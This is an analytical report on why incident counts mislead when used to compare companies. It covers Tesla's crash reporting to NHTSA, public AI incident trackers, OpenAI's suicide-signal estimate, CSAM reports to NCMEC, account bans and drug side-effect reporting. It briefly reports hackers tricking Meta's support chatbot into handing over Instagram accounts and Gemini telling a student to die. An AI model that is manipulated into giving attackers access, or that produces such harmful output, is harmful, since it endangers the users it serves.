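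NHTSA also tested Tesla's system against those of other manufacturers. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and switched off automatic steering if they persisted. Other systems let the driver steer and then resumed without further action by the driver. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. The agency also said the name "Autopilot" could mislead because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

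Tesla had already filed a recall in December 2023 covering all of its roughly two million cars with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and offered a software update with better warnings.

NHTSA concluded that telemetry did not fully account for the difference between Tesla's crash reports and those of its competitors. It based this conclusion on a qualitative review of how long hazards were visible, whether drivers could have avoided the crashes, and how the cars and drivers behaved. The agency said it had not relied on a "simplistic crash rate comparison".

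This method avoids much of the detection problem. If Honda failed to report a thousand crashes, that would change Tesla's share but not how long a Tesla driver had to see a stationary truck. The review is therefore good evidence that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, with fatal results.

It is much weaker evidence about how Tesla compares with other companies. NHTSA did not estimate how much of the gap telemetry explains, and its closing papers contain no equivalent analysis of hundreds of competitors' crashes. Drivers of other cars may also have looked away for ten seconds and crashed without the manufacturer finding out. The comparison of designs gives a reason to expect more such crashes in Teslas, but it does not show how many more.

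### Gaps in Tesla's own data

Tesla's telemetry also misses crashes. The data reach Tesla only if the car has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged the antenna. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned about through telemetry, and said the gaps affected even severe crashes.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the same concern in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They wrote that a violent enough crash can disable the equipment that should report it, and that this had reportedly happened in several fatal cases. If so, the data may be least reliable for some of the worst crashes.

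Tesla often misses milder crashes for a different reason. It generally receives crash data only when the car fires a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. In NHTSA's national data for 2021, only 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment.

Tesla probably detects more than 18% of its reportable crashes, because many of the other 82% are too minor to count under the order, seat-belt tensioners can fire when airbags do not, and Tesla also hears from customers and lawyers. The figure matters more for claims about crashes in general, since a crash rate limited to airbag deployments or similar events leaves out most of the crashes that police record. The reportable crashes Tesla is likely to miss are those in which someone goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, but no airbag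 or seat-belt tensioner fires.

Tesla has also had trouble identifying crashes in the data it does receive. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation of how Full Self-Driving handles conditions such as glare and fog. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period it studied. One crash in the investigation killed someone on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

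### The audit of Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's crash reporting to check whether the company was meeting its legal duties. NHTSA (2025) had identified numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

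The delays alone do not prove a violation, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent on 10 October, NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash, and attached a list of more than a hundred reports. The agency also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021, details of faulty communication modules in the cars, and confirmation that Tesla had finished searching its older data for overlooked crashes.

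NHTSA also asked Tesla how it handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not support. An allegation counts as notice, so a company that used its telemetry to screen out such claims would report too few crashes. NHTSA did not say that Tesla does this, but it asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that Tesla had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver.

Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day it was due. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of that response secret. In October 2026, Electrek's tracker still described Tesla as under investigation for its crash reporting.

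The audit also makes Tesla's recent trend harder to interpret. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026 and found that crashes had risen faster than miles driven. The cars may have become more dangerous per mile, or drivers may now use the system on harder roads. But if Tesla did repair its data collection in 2025, it may also be finding crashes it would previously have missed.

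Better telemetry probably explains a substantial part of Tesla's 85% share, though nobody has measured how much. Crash reports are therefore a poor basis for ranking Tesla against Honda or Ford. The difference in telemetry does not undermine NHTSA's findings about Autopilot, which came from examining individual crashes, and it does not show that Tesla reports every crash it should.

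## Whose incidents reach the public AI incident trackers?

Carmakers have a legal duty to report the crashes they know about. Few other AI companies have a similar duty, so people who want to compare them usually turn to public trackers, which collect incidents mainly from the news. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a fourth, which reanalyses AIID's cases.

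### How the trackers find and sort cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", as its founder, Sean McGregor, put it in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk to a US government workshop. A research assistant took keywords from two existing collections of links, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore advises readers to treat the data as representative of "public incidents", not all incidents known within the industry.

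Anyone can now submit a report, and human editors review it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most of these contributors send in articles about incidents that they come across, though some also run keyword searches. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in AIID on 5 May 2024. The most common source was the Guardian, followed by the Verge and the New York Times.

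AIID's editors follow the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A case qualifies if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors add later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing entry. They may also keep one entry for a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, alongside entries for single events within it, so a count of entries can include the same harm twice. They tag each entry with a developer, who built or supplied the technology, and a deployer, who operated or used it.

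AIM is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that involve AI, and a small language model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

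Another model writes a summary from three articles, favouring prominent outlets, and compares the event with the ten most similar entries to decide whether they belong together. AIM collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. By mid-2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with AIID's 1,460 incidents.

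Like AIID, AIAAIC reviews submissions from the public, but it also covers controversies. Its 905 entries in May 2024 included one about ChatGPT briefly producing gibberish and one about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. Whether these are incidents depends on the definition. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents in AIID's reports and score their severity across ten categories of harm. The scores may help readers distinguish serious incidents from minor ones, but the tracker omits any incident that AIID has missed.

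### The press does the detecting

Whether a harm enters these trackers depends less on the company's own monitoring than on whether a journalist hears of it and finds it interesting. Mengesha and colleagues judge that a harm is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic, obviously caused by AI and suffered by vocal English-speaking consumers. In August 2023, for example, a software glitch in which Snapchat's chatbot posted a two-toned image was recorded as an incident after some users mistook the image for a photo of their own ceiling. If a credit-scoring model wrongly penalised certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, thousands of people could be refused loans without anyone writing about it.

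Companies add very little to AIID themselves. In 2023, AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet AIID's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a spokesperson's answer to a journalist.

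AIID's sources are almost all in English. AIAAIC's entries also favor English-speaking countries. In May 2024, 424 of its 905 entries concerned the United States alone. The United Kingdom had 59, more than China's 53 or India's 21, though China and India each have about 20 times as many people. A Chinese chatbot company could have few entries in these trackers simply because its users complain in Chinese.

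Lawsuits raise a vendor's count because they give journalists a named company, a victim and a document to quote. The trackers accept allegations, so the case does not have to succeed. In AIID, a lawsuit adds an incident only if the harm was not already recorded. In AIM, a lawsuit filed months after a death may well become a second entry, and a settlement may well become a third. A company that settles a complaint before anyone files a suit may have no entry for it.

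Incident records often omit companies that supply other businesses. In December 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The sources that Allmendinger and colleagues used name Amazon but not the maker of the machine. When they added the suppliers of components, such as the general-purpose model inside another company's product, their sample of 1,901 incidents grew by only 53. Alphabet accounted for 11 of these, Meta for 10, Amazon for 7 and NVIDIA for 6. The coding rules required a passage in the sources to support each supplier's name, so a model that journalists did not mention could not count. The increase may also be small because components rarely cause harm.

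The makers of tools used for fraud and abuse are even harder to identify. A victim of voice cloning, for example, seldom learns which company's software was used. Of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection, 3,828 involved malicious use, and for 1,706 of those the sources named neither the system's provider nor an organisation that deployed it.

An editor's interest in a topic can make up for some of this. Richards and colleagues found seven AIID incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They suspected that the focus on police technology came from a small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. ShotSpotter's count may therefore reflect those editors' interests more than how it compares with other police suppliers.

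### Seventy-seven entries, three cases

Mengesha and colleagues searched both AIM and AIID for their study of chatbots and self-harm, and compared 2024 with 2025. AIM has no bulk download, so they used its filters to select US cases that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, injury or psychological harm. They then used a language model to pick out the entries that fitted the study's definition of harm.

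It found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The researchers read them, removed composite stories (which describe a general pattern rather than one event), and merged duplicates. That left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | Nearly tenfold |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | Threefold |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | Sixfold |
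| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | Threefold |

Of AIID's other six matches for 2025, three were safety tests and three were composite entries, one of which was drawn from OpenAI's own statistics. AIID had twice as many individual cases as AIM, even though AIM is about six times as large, so a tracker's size doesn't reliably show how many separate harms it contains.

A count of AIM's raw matches would suggest that these harms rose almost tenfold in a year. Individual cases rose only threefold in each tracker, while the researchers' own estimate of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds. Both trackers have too few cases for the threefold rise to be good evidence of the trend.

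The same inflation could distort a comparison between companies, though Mengesha and colleagues did not break the matches down by vendor. If one chatbot company faces a single lawsuit that makes the news at each hearing, and another has three cases that each get one day of coverage, AIM could easily hold more entries for the first.

### What the vendor tallies count

Three studies give figures for named companies.

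| Study | Incidents and date | Whom it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Nene | 657 in AIID, 5 May 2024 | Deployers | Tesla 39, Facebook 36, Google 28, Amazon 21, OpenAI 20, Cruise 12; unknown 23 |
| Richards and colleagues | 962 in AIID, with 4,743 reports, 10 March 2025 | Developers and deployers | 16 large technology companies involved in 35% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, up to September 2026 | Providers and deployers that file with the US securities regulator | Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft involved in 76% |

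Tesla's lead in the first row is only three incidents, and it may depend on how editors wrote company names. Richards and colleagues searched AIID using a list of large technology companies that has separate entries for Facebook and Meta, and for Google, YouTube and Alphabet. If AIID had four more incidents under "Meta" or "Instagram" in May 2024, the combined company would have come first. Agarwal and Nene used the table to show that AIID mostly covers American companies, not to rank companies by safety.

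In the second study, the number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58. Richards and colleagues advise against using this number to measure how much attention an incident received. One prolific submitter said they stopped adding articles about an incident when new ones contained no further information, or when they ran out of time.

The 76% in the third study is a share of the 1,901 incidents, about a fifth of the full collection, for which an involved company had made the necessary regulatory filings before and after the event. The table omits OpenAI because it is a private company, but Allmendinger and colleagues note that it has more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, so it would rank second. Among private companies, TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most incidents.

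Restricting the data to companies with filings also changes the mix of harms. Malicious use makes up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the 1,901 incidents in the restricted set, while system failures and related safety problems rise from 13% to 30%. A carmaker's typical incidents are more likely to be included than those of a company whose image generator is popular with scammers.

Missed duplicates could also inflate some totals. Allmendinger and colleagues mostly looked for duplicates among records dated within 45 days of each other, and told the language model to keep records separate when it was unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. A death and a lawsuit about it six months later could therefore be counted as two incidents, which is most likely to happen to companies that stay in the news.

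Tesla's crashes are also recorded separately, so we can use them to check these tallies. Tesla had the most incidents of any deployer in the May 2024 table, but by September 2026 both Alphabet and OpenAI had more. Yet the crashes Tesla reported to NHTSA tripled between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. If tracker counts followed harm, one might expect those crashes to have fallen or grown slowly. Tesla probably fell in the ranking more because of the many stories about chatbots and differences between the two studies than because of what happened on the road.

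AIID also contains very few of Tesla's crashes. In March 2025, Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crash incidents in AIID, while Tesla had reported more than 1,600 crashes to NHTSA by that January. That is about one AIID entry for every 39 crashes in the federal data, though the figures are not strictly comparable because one AIID entry can cover several crashes and some entries predate NHTSA's order.

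### Developer, deployer or both

The developer and the deployer are the same in almost 45% of AIID's incidents, as when Google's own chatbot insults a student. For most of the others, a company's total depends on whether the analyst counts incidents by developer or by deployer.

Suppose Company M makes a language model. Its own chatbot causes four incidents, and customer-service bots that an airline and a bank built on its model cause six more. Company T builds and runs all its own products, which cause six incidents.

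| Rule | Company M | Company T |
|---|---|---|
| Count deployers | 4 | 6 |
| Count developers | 10 | 6 |
| Count either role | 10 | 6 |
| Split each incident equally between developer and deployer | 7 | 6 |
| Count developers, but the press names M's model in only one of its customers' six incidents | 5 | 6 |

Company M looks better than Company T if the analyst counts incidents by deployer and worse if the analyst counts them by developer. Its record also looks better if journalists do not ask which model the airline's bot runs on. Counting by developer is the natural choice for judging the safety of models, but it is more affected by this missing information, because a passenger can see whose website a bot is on but not whose model it uses.

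Analysts also disagree about who counts as a deployer. Atherton and McGregor include anyone who intentionally used the system, even an attacker. When hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts in 2026, AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues counted only Meta. They follow the EU AI Act, under which a person who uses AI privately is not a deployer. When Google's Gemini told a student to die, they therefore recorded Google as the provider and nobody as the deployer.

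For their results by company, they assign each incident to its deployers, or to its providers if they cannot identify a deployer. If this gives several companies, they divide the incident equally among them. They would therefore assign all six of the airline's and the bank's incidents to those two companies, and none to Company M.

### What the maintainers say the data are for

McGregor defends AIID as a way to help people learn from failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he compares it with the accident records that helped make flying safe, and argues for a "blameless safety culture" in which the first failure of a kind is a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. He had hoped companies would share their own incidents, but says fear of lawsuits has discouraged them.

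Biased selection matters much less for this purpose. An engineer who designs warehouse robots can learn from the bear-repellent accident without knowing how many others went unreported. The maintainers also acknowledge some limits of their counts. Atherton and McGregor warn that the totals on AIID's company pages reflect current tagging practice and may change after a clean-up, and the OECD says that AIM probably captures only a subset of incidents.

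Press articles rarely explain why a system failed, which weakens the learning defence. Richards and colleagues accept this criticism and argue that AIID is more useful for studying how companies, courts and the public respond to harm.

McGregor goes further and calls AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". The data do not support that description, because a measure needs a reasonably stable relation to what it measures, and AIID's relation to harm varies with the product, the language and the interests of its contributors. Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, claim more modestly that incident databases give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

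McGregor also mentions that the Guardian relied on AIID's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". The many cases in AIID show that such fraud is common and varied, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast it is growing. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not disclose what they do and failed attempts go unreported.

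The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is more careful. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, but doesn't present the shares as rates of harm. Reading them that way can be misleading. If privacy stories stay at 100 a year while the total grows from 500 to 1,000, their share falls from 20% to 10%, even though the number of reported privacy harms hasn't changed.

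Changes in method also make trends harder to read. AIM switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. AIID's editors accept or reject reports under what the database calls a "growing rule set". Reclassifying old entries cannot recover cases that nobody submitted at the time.

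## What happens when an AI company publishes its own figures?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this meant about 1.2 million people. The AI Incident Database (AIID) soon included the estimate in an incident that listed OpenAI as the vendor. Google had published no such estimate for its chatbot Gemini, so there was no similar figure to record against Google.

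### How OpenAI arrived at 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company produced its figures. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how much real ChatGPT traffic matched. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Some users belong to more than one group.

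Such rare conversations are hard to count. OpenAI explained that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of them. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users discuss suicidal plans. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and about 600 by mistake. The measured rate would be 0.15%, but two in five flags would be false. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.12% instead, the measured rate would be 0.21%, with no change in what users said.

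These error rates are invented because OpenAI's post does not give the real ones. The company warned that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its estimates, and that its future figures may not be comparable with the current ones.

The 0.15% counts people who show signs of suicidal intent, however the chatbot responds, so it also doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Some of these people were probably suicidal before they opened the app, and ChatGPT may have persuaded some of them to call a helpline. In the formula for recorded incidents, the figure is closer to exposure than to harm.

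To estimate harm from these figures, we would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly and how often a bad response makes things worse. OpenAI partly addressed the first question. It estimated that recent changes had cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself for ordinary traffic. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI did not estimate how often a bad response leads to injury or death.

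News outlets varied in how carefully they reported the estimate. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) left "potential" out of its headline but included it in the article. heise online's *ChatGPT* opened with "millions of people", which overstates 1.2 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did the same multiplication as Dawn but added that the estimates were rough and the groups overlapped.

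### How the estimate became an incident

*Incident 1253* in the AI Incident Database (AIID), "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions", gives the date of OpenAI's post as the date of the incident and lists ChatGPT users among those harmed. The editors filed the post as OpenAI's response to the incident, although it is also the source of the numbers.

The entry also cites a WIRED article reporting that some users had been hospitalised or had died after long conversations with ChatGPT, and that families blamed the chatbot. But the "large scale" in the title comes from OpenAI's estimates.

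The entry adds only one to OpenAI's total in a count of incidents, but it matters far more in a count of the harms within each incident. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate a range for the number of harms in each matching AIID entry. Their total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement, and the other on an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

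OpenAI's figure is a poor basis for counting harmful responses because it includes people to whom ChatGPT responded well. Mengesha and colleagues made better use of the same 0.15% when they treated it as exposure to estimate the trend. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the AIID total, which was only a minimum, far below their main estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025. But anyone who divided the AIID harms by vendor would assign thousands to OpenAI because of its own disclosure, and none to a company that had made the same estimate and kept it private.

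Mengesha and colleagues found no comparable figure from Google for Gemini by May 2026, and Google doesn't appear to have published one since. The gap matters because Gemini is widely used. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey of US adults who had used chatbots for health information, in which 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini. Google's *An update on our mental health work*, from April 2026, describes features for users in crisis and $4 million in funding for an initiative that helps train staff and volunteers for critical conversations.

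OpenAI and Anthropic have since shared more data, though not with the public. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), both scanned users' chats and sent anonymised patterns to Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Transluce used them to make its simulated users more realistic, then tested 77 versions of AI models in over 50,000 simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with role play and creative writing about suicide. A company cannot improve its result in such a test by disclosing less, but the test does not measure how many people come to harm.

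epocrates (2026), a medical information service, summarised a study by McBain and colleagues of mental health discussions in public chatbot conversations. They called for standardised reporting so that researchers and regulators could compare chatbots and follow changes over time.

### Amazon's million reports

Companies' reports of child sexual abuse material provide a second test, with far larger numbers. In the United States these reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2023 Reports by ESP* explains that US online services must report apparent abuse material once they become aware of it. The law does not require them to look for it, so detection is left to the company, as it is under NHTSA's crash order. The law also does not specify what a report must contain.

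NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon AI Services.

Amazon was checking public web material before using it to train AI models. Its software compared files with a database of known abuse images and reported the matches. None of the images were AI-generated. Amazon had also set the software to accept loose matches, to miss as little as possible.

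The first figures came out in July 2025, when the New York Times wrote that there had been 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". Nobody outside Amazon, except perhaps NCMEC, knew that Amazon's reports concerned training data until Bloomberg revealed it in January 2026.

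In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn, who had studied AI-generated abuse material at Stanford, traced the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because its model had produced an abusive image, because a user had asked for one or uploaded a known one, or because the company had found one in training data. The New York Times had corrected its story the next day, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, but only to add that the total also included attempts to create such material.

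The count shrank further after human review. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had reported 1,098,047 possible cases in 2025. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. NCMEC's *Generative AI* now gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000". AI-related reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 on the original figures, but sixfold on the revised ones.

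For six months, Amazon looked like the worst AI company, with five times as many reports as OpenAI, the next highest. Pfefferkorn pointed out that this misled people who wanted to choose a safe product, because Amazon was trying to keep abuse material out of its models. A developer that trained on the same web pages without checking them would have had nothing to report.

Amazon is still partly to blame. Its reports were useless to the police because none contained a location or information about a suspect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep such details. Pfefferkorn thought Amazon could have explained from the start what the reports were.

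Even the 4,376 confirmed cases are not AI incidents as defined here, since the images were already on the web and Amazon removed them before training. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people check matches before it reports them. It should therefore file far fewer reports in 2026, even if the web contains just as much abuse material.

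### Other companies' reports to NCMEC

The table shows the totals for companies whose main business is AI, with Amazon's AI unit for comparison.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1,098,047 reports, 4,376 confirmed | – |
| xAI | More than 135,000 reports | More than 127,000 by 22 April |
| OpenAI | About 75,000 reports from January to June | 126,597 reports from January to June |
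| Anthropic | 5,618 pieces of content | 15,079 reports from January to June |
| Invoke AI | 2,838 reports | – |

The xAI figures come from a letter to Grassley by Fernández (2026), who heads the company's government affairs for the Americas. OpenAI's 2026 figure comes from its *Trust & transparency* page. The table can't include Google because, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the company publishes its reports to NCMEC without separating those that involve AI.

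The companies also count different things. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image. Fernández said that xAI resubmitted reports for 28,255 users after NCMEC complained that they lacked detail, and the Senate committee says the resubmission covered all of xAI's past reports. If so, xAI filed nearly five reports per user in 2025. Anthropic published the number of pieces of content for 2025 but the number of reports for 2026.

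Changes in detection also make each company's trend hard to interpret. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, partly because the company had expanded its capacity to review them.

At Anthropic, the effect of better detection is less clear. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it searched only for matches with known images. By the second half it was also using classifiers, and Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005. Known images seem to account for more of the increase since then than the classifiers do. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of the company's reports came from known images and only 2,018 from the classifier for new material (Anthropic, 2026). More users, wider scanning and more abuse could each explain the rise in known images.

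European data provide much better evidence that scanning affects the count. In December 2020, EU rules stopped online platforms from scanning voluntarily for abuse material. Reports for EU countries then fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption let the scanning resume, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The abuse itself is unlikely to have fallen by more than half and then risen again when the law changed. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so companies with many European users may report less this year for the same reason.

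The reports also describe very different events. Among the AI-related reports for 2025, over 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and over 30,000 concerned attempts to create it by uploading a file with a text prompt. Over 145,000 concerned users who, without a prompt, used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file. About 133,000 more contained too little information to tell how AI was involved. A company that blocks and reports every attempt can file more reports than one whose product generates the images undetected. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures do not fully show how much exploitation occurs on any platform.

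### Bans and threat reports

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. Anthropic (2025) gave the earliest figures in the table.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
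| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. Growth in users or in misuse could partly explain this, but the higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic also became quicker to ban people who had done nothing wrong. It had already widened its stated grounds for a ban in the second half of 2025. Previously it cited only its usage policy, which sets out what people may do with its models, but it now also cites its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. The total can therefore include people who only signed up from an unsupported country.

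A ban count mostly reflects how many violators a company catches, and a ban may prevent harm. Suppose two chatbot companies each have 1,000 users who want to write scam emails. One bans 900 of them before they send anything, and the other bans 100. The first company has nine times as many bans and one-ninth as many active scammers. Counts of blocked requests have the same problem, since a company can only count the requests its filters recognise. Some bans follow real harm, but the total doesn't show how many. An index that treats bans as incidents, as Trout and colleagues' index partly does, therefore risks penalising the company with better filters.

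Threat reports, in which companies describe how criminals, spies and other attackers used their models, are more informative about individual cases. Anthropic's include reports from March, August and November 2025 and September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises the most recent one, which includes an operation that used groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic traced it to two people it described as undergraduates in China. The whole operation is one case study, so counting cases would be a poor way to measure the scale of the harm.

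OpenAI and Google publish similar threat reports. The companies choose which investigations to describe, and a company with more investigators will probably have more to choose from. The number of cases in these reports is therefore no better than the number of bans for comparing companies.

The closest thing to a common format comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that requires regular content moderation reports. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* accompanies data in the law's standard template and covers the whole year. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also uses a required template, but covers only May to December 2025 and only some features of its chatbot. The template makes the companies' categories more similar, but the companies can still differ in how well they find violations.

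Other companies have less to publish because they see less of how their models are used. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer can't scan their conversations or ban their accounts, however much harm results. During 2026, AI companies also changed how they monitor their internal AI agents, so counts of those agents' misbehaviour differ before and after the changes.

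## What does drug and device safety teach about comparing manufacturers?

Medicines regulators have dealt with uneven reporting for decades. They receive millions of side-effect reports a year, but most side effects go unreported, and some manufacturers pass on far more reports than others. Regulators have found ways to use the reports without treating their number as a measure of harm.

### Reports without a denominator

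Much of what regulators learn about a medicine after it goes on sale comes from spontaneous reporting. Doctors, pharmacists and patients choose whether to report a problem to the regulator or to the manufacturer, which must pass on serious cases. Spontaneous reporting does not count the people who took the medicine without trouble.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, including FAERS for drug reports. In March 2026 it began merging them into one.

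Someone who reports a problem does not have to show that the drug caused it. FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* distinguishes an adverse event, which is any unexpected medical problem in someone who took a drug, from an adverse drug reaction, which the drug caused. If a man has a heart attack a week after starting an arthritis pill, that is an adverse event whether or not the pill caused it.

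The FDA refuses to derive rates from these reports. Anyone who opens its public dashboard must first accept a disclaimer, which the law firm Reed Smith quotes in *FDA AEMS*. According to the disclaimer, the reports alone are not enough to determine how common a side effect is, because people may under-report it and nobody knows how often patients use the drug. These two problems correspond to the capture rate and the exposure in the formula for recorded incidents. The FDA also tells the public not to use the dashboard alone to compare the safety of different drugs.

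### How many side effects go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for side effects in a group of patients, so researchers could work out how many had also reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

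Serious reactions went unreported only somewhat less often. In the general-practice studies that gave separate figures for serious reactions, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In the hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In the 19 studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

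Reporting rates can vary widely even among similar severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off. Only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported about 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs.

The spread of these estimates matters more than the median for comparing products, because equal under-reporting would not change their ranking. If 82% of reactions to one drug went unreported, and 98% of reactions to an equally harmful drug did, the first drug would have nine times as many reports (18% of reactions versus 2%). The review compared settings and types of reaction, not manufacturers, so this ninefold gap is only an indication of how much reporting rates can differ.

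### Launches, warnings and lawsuits

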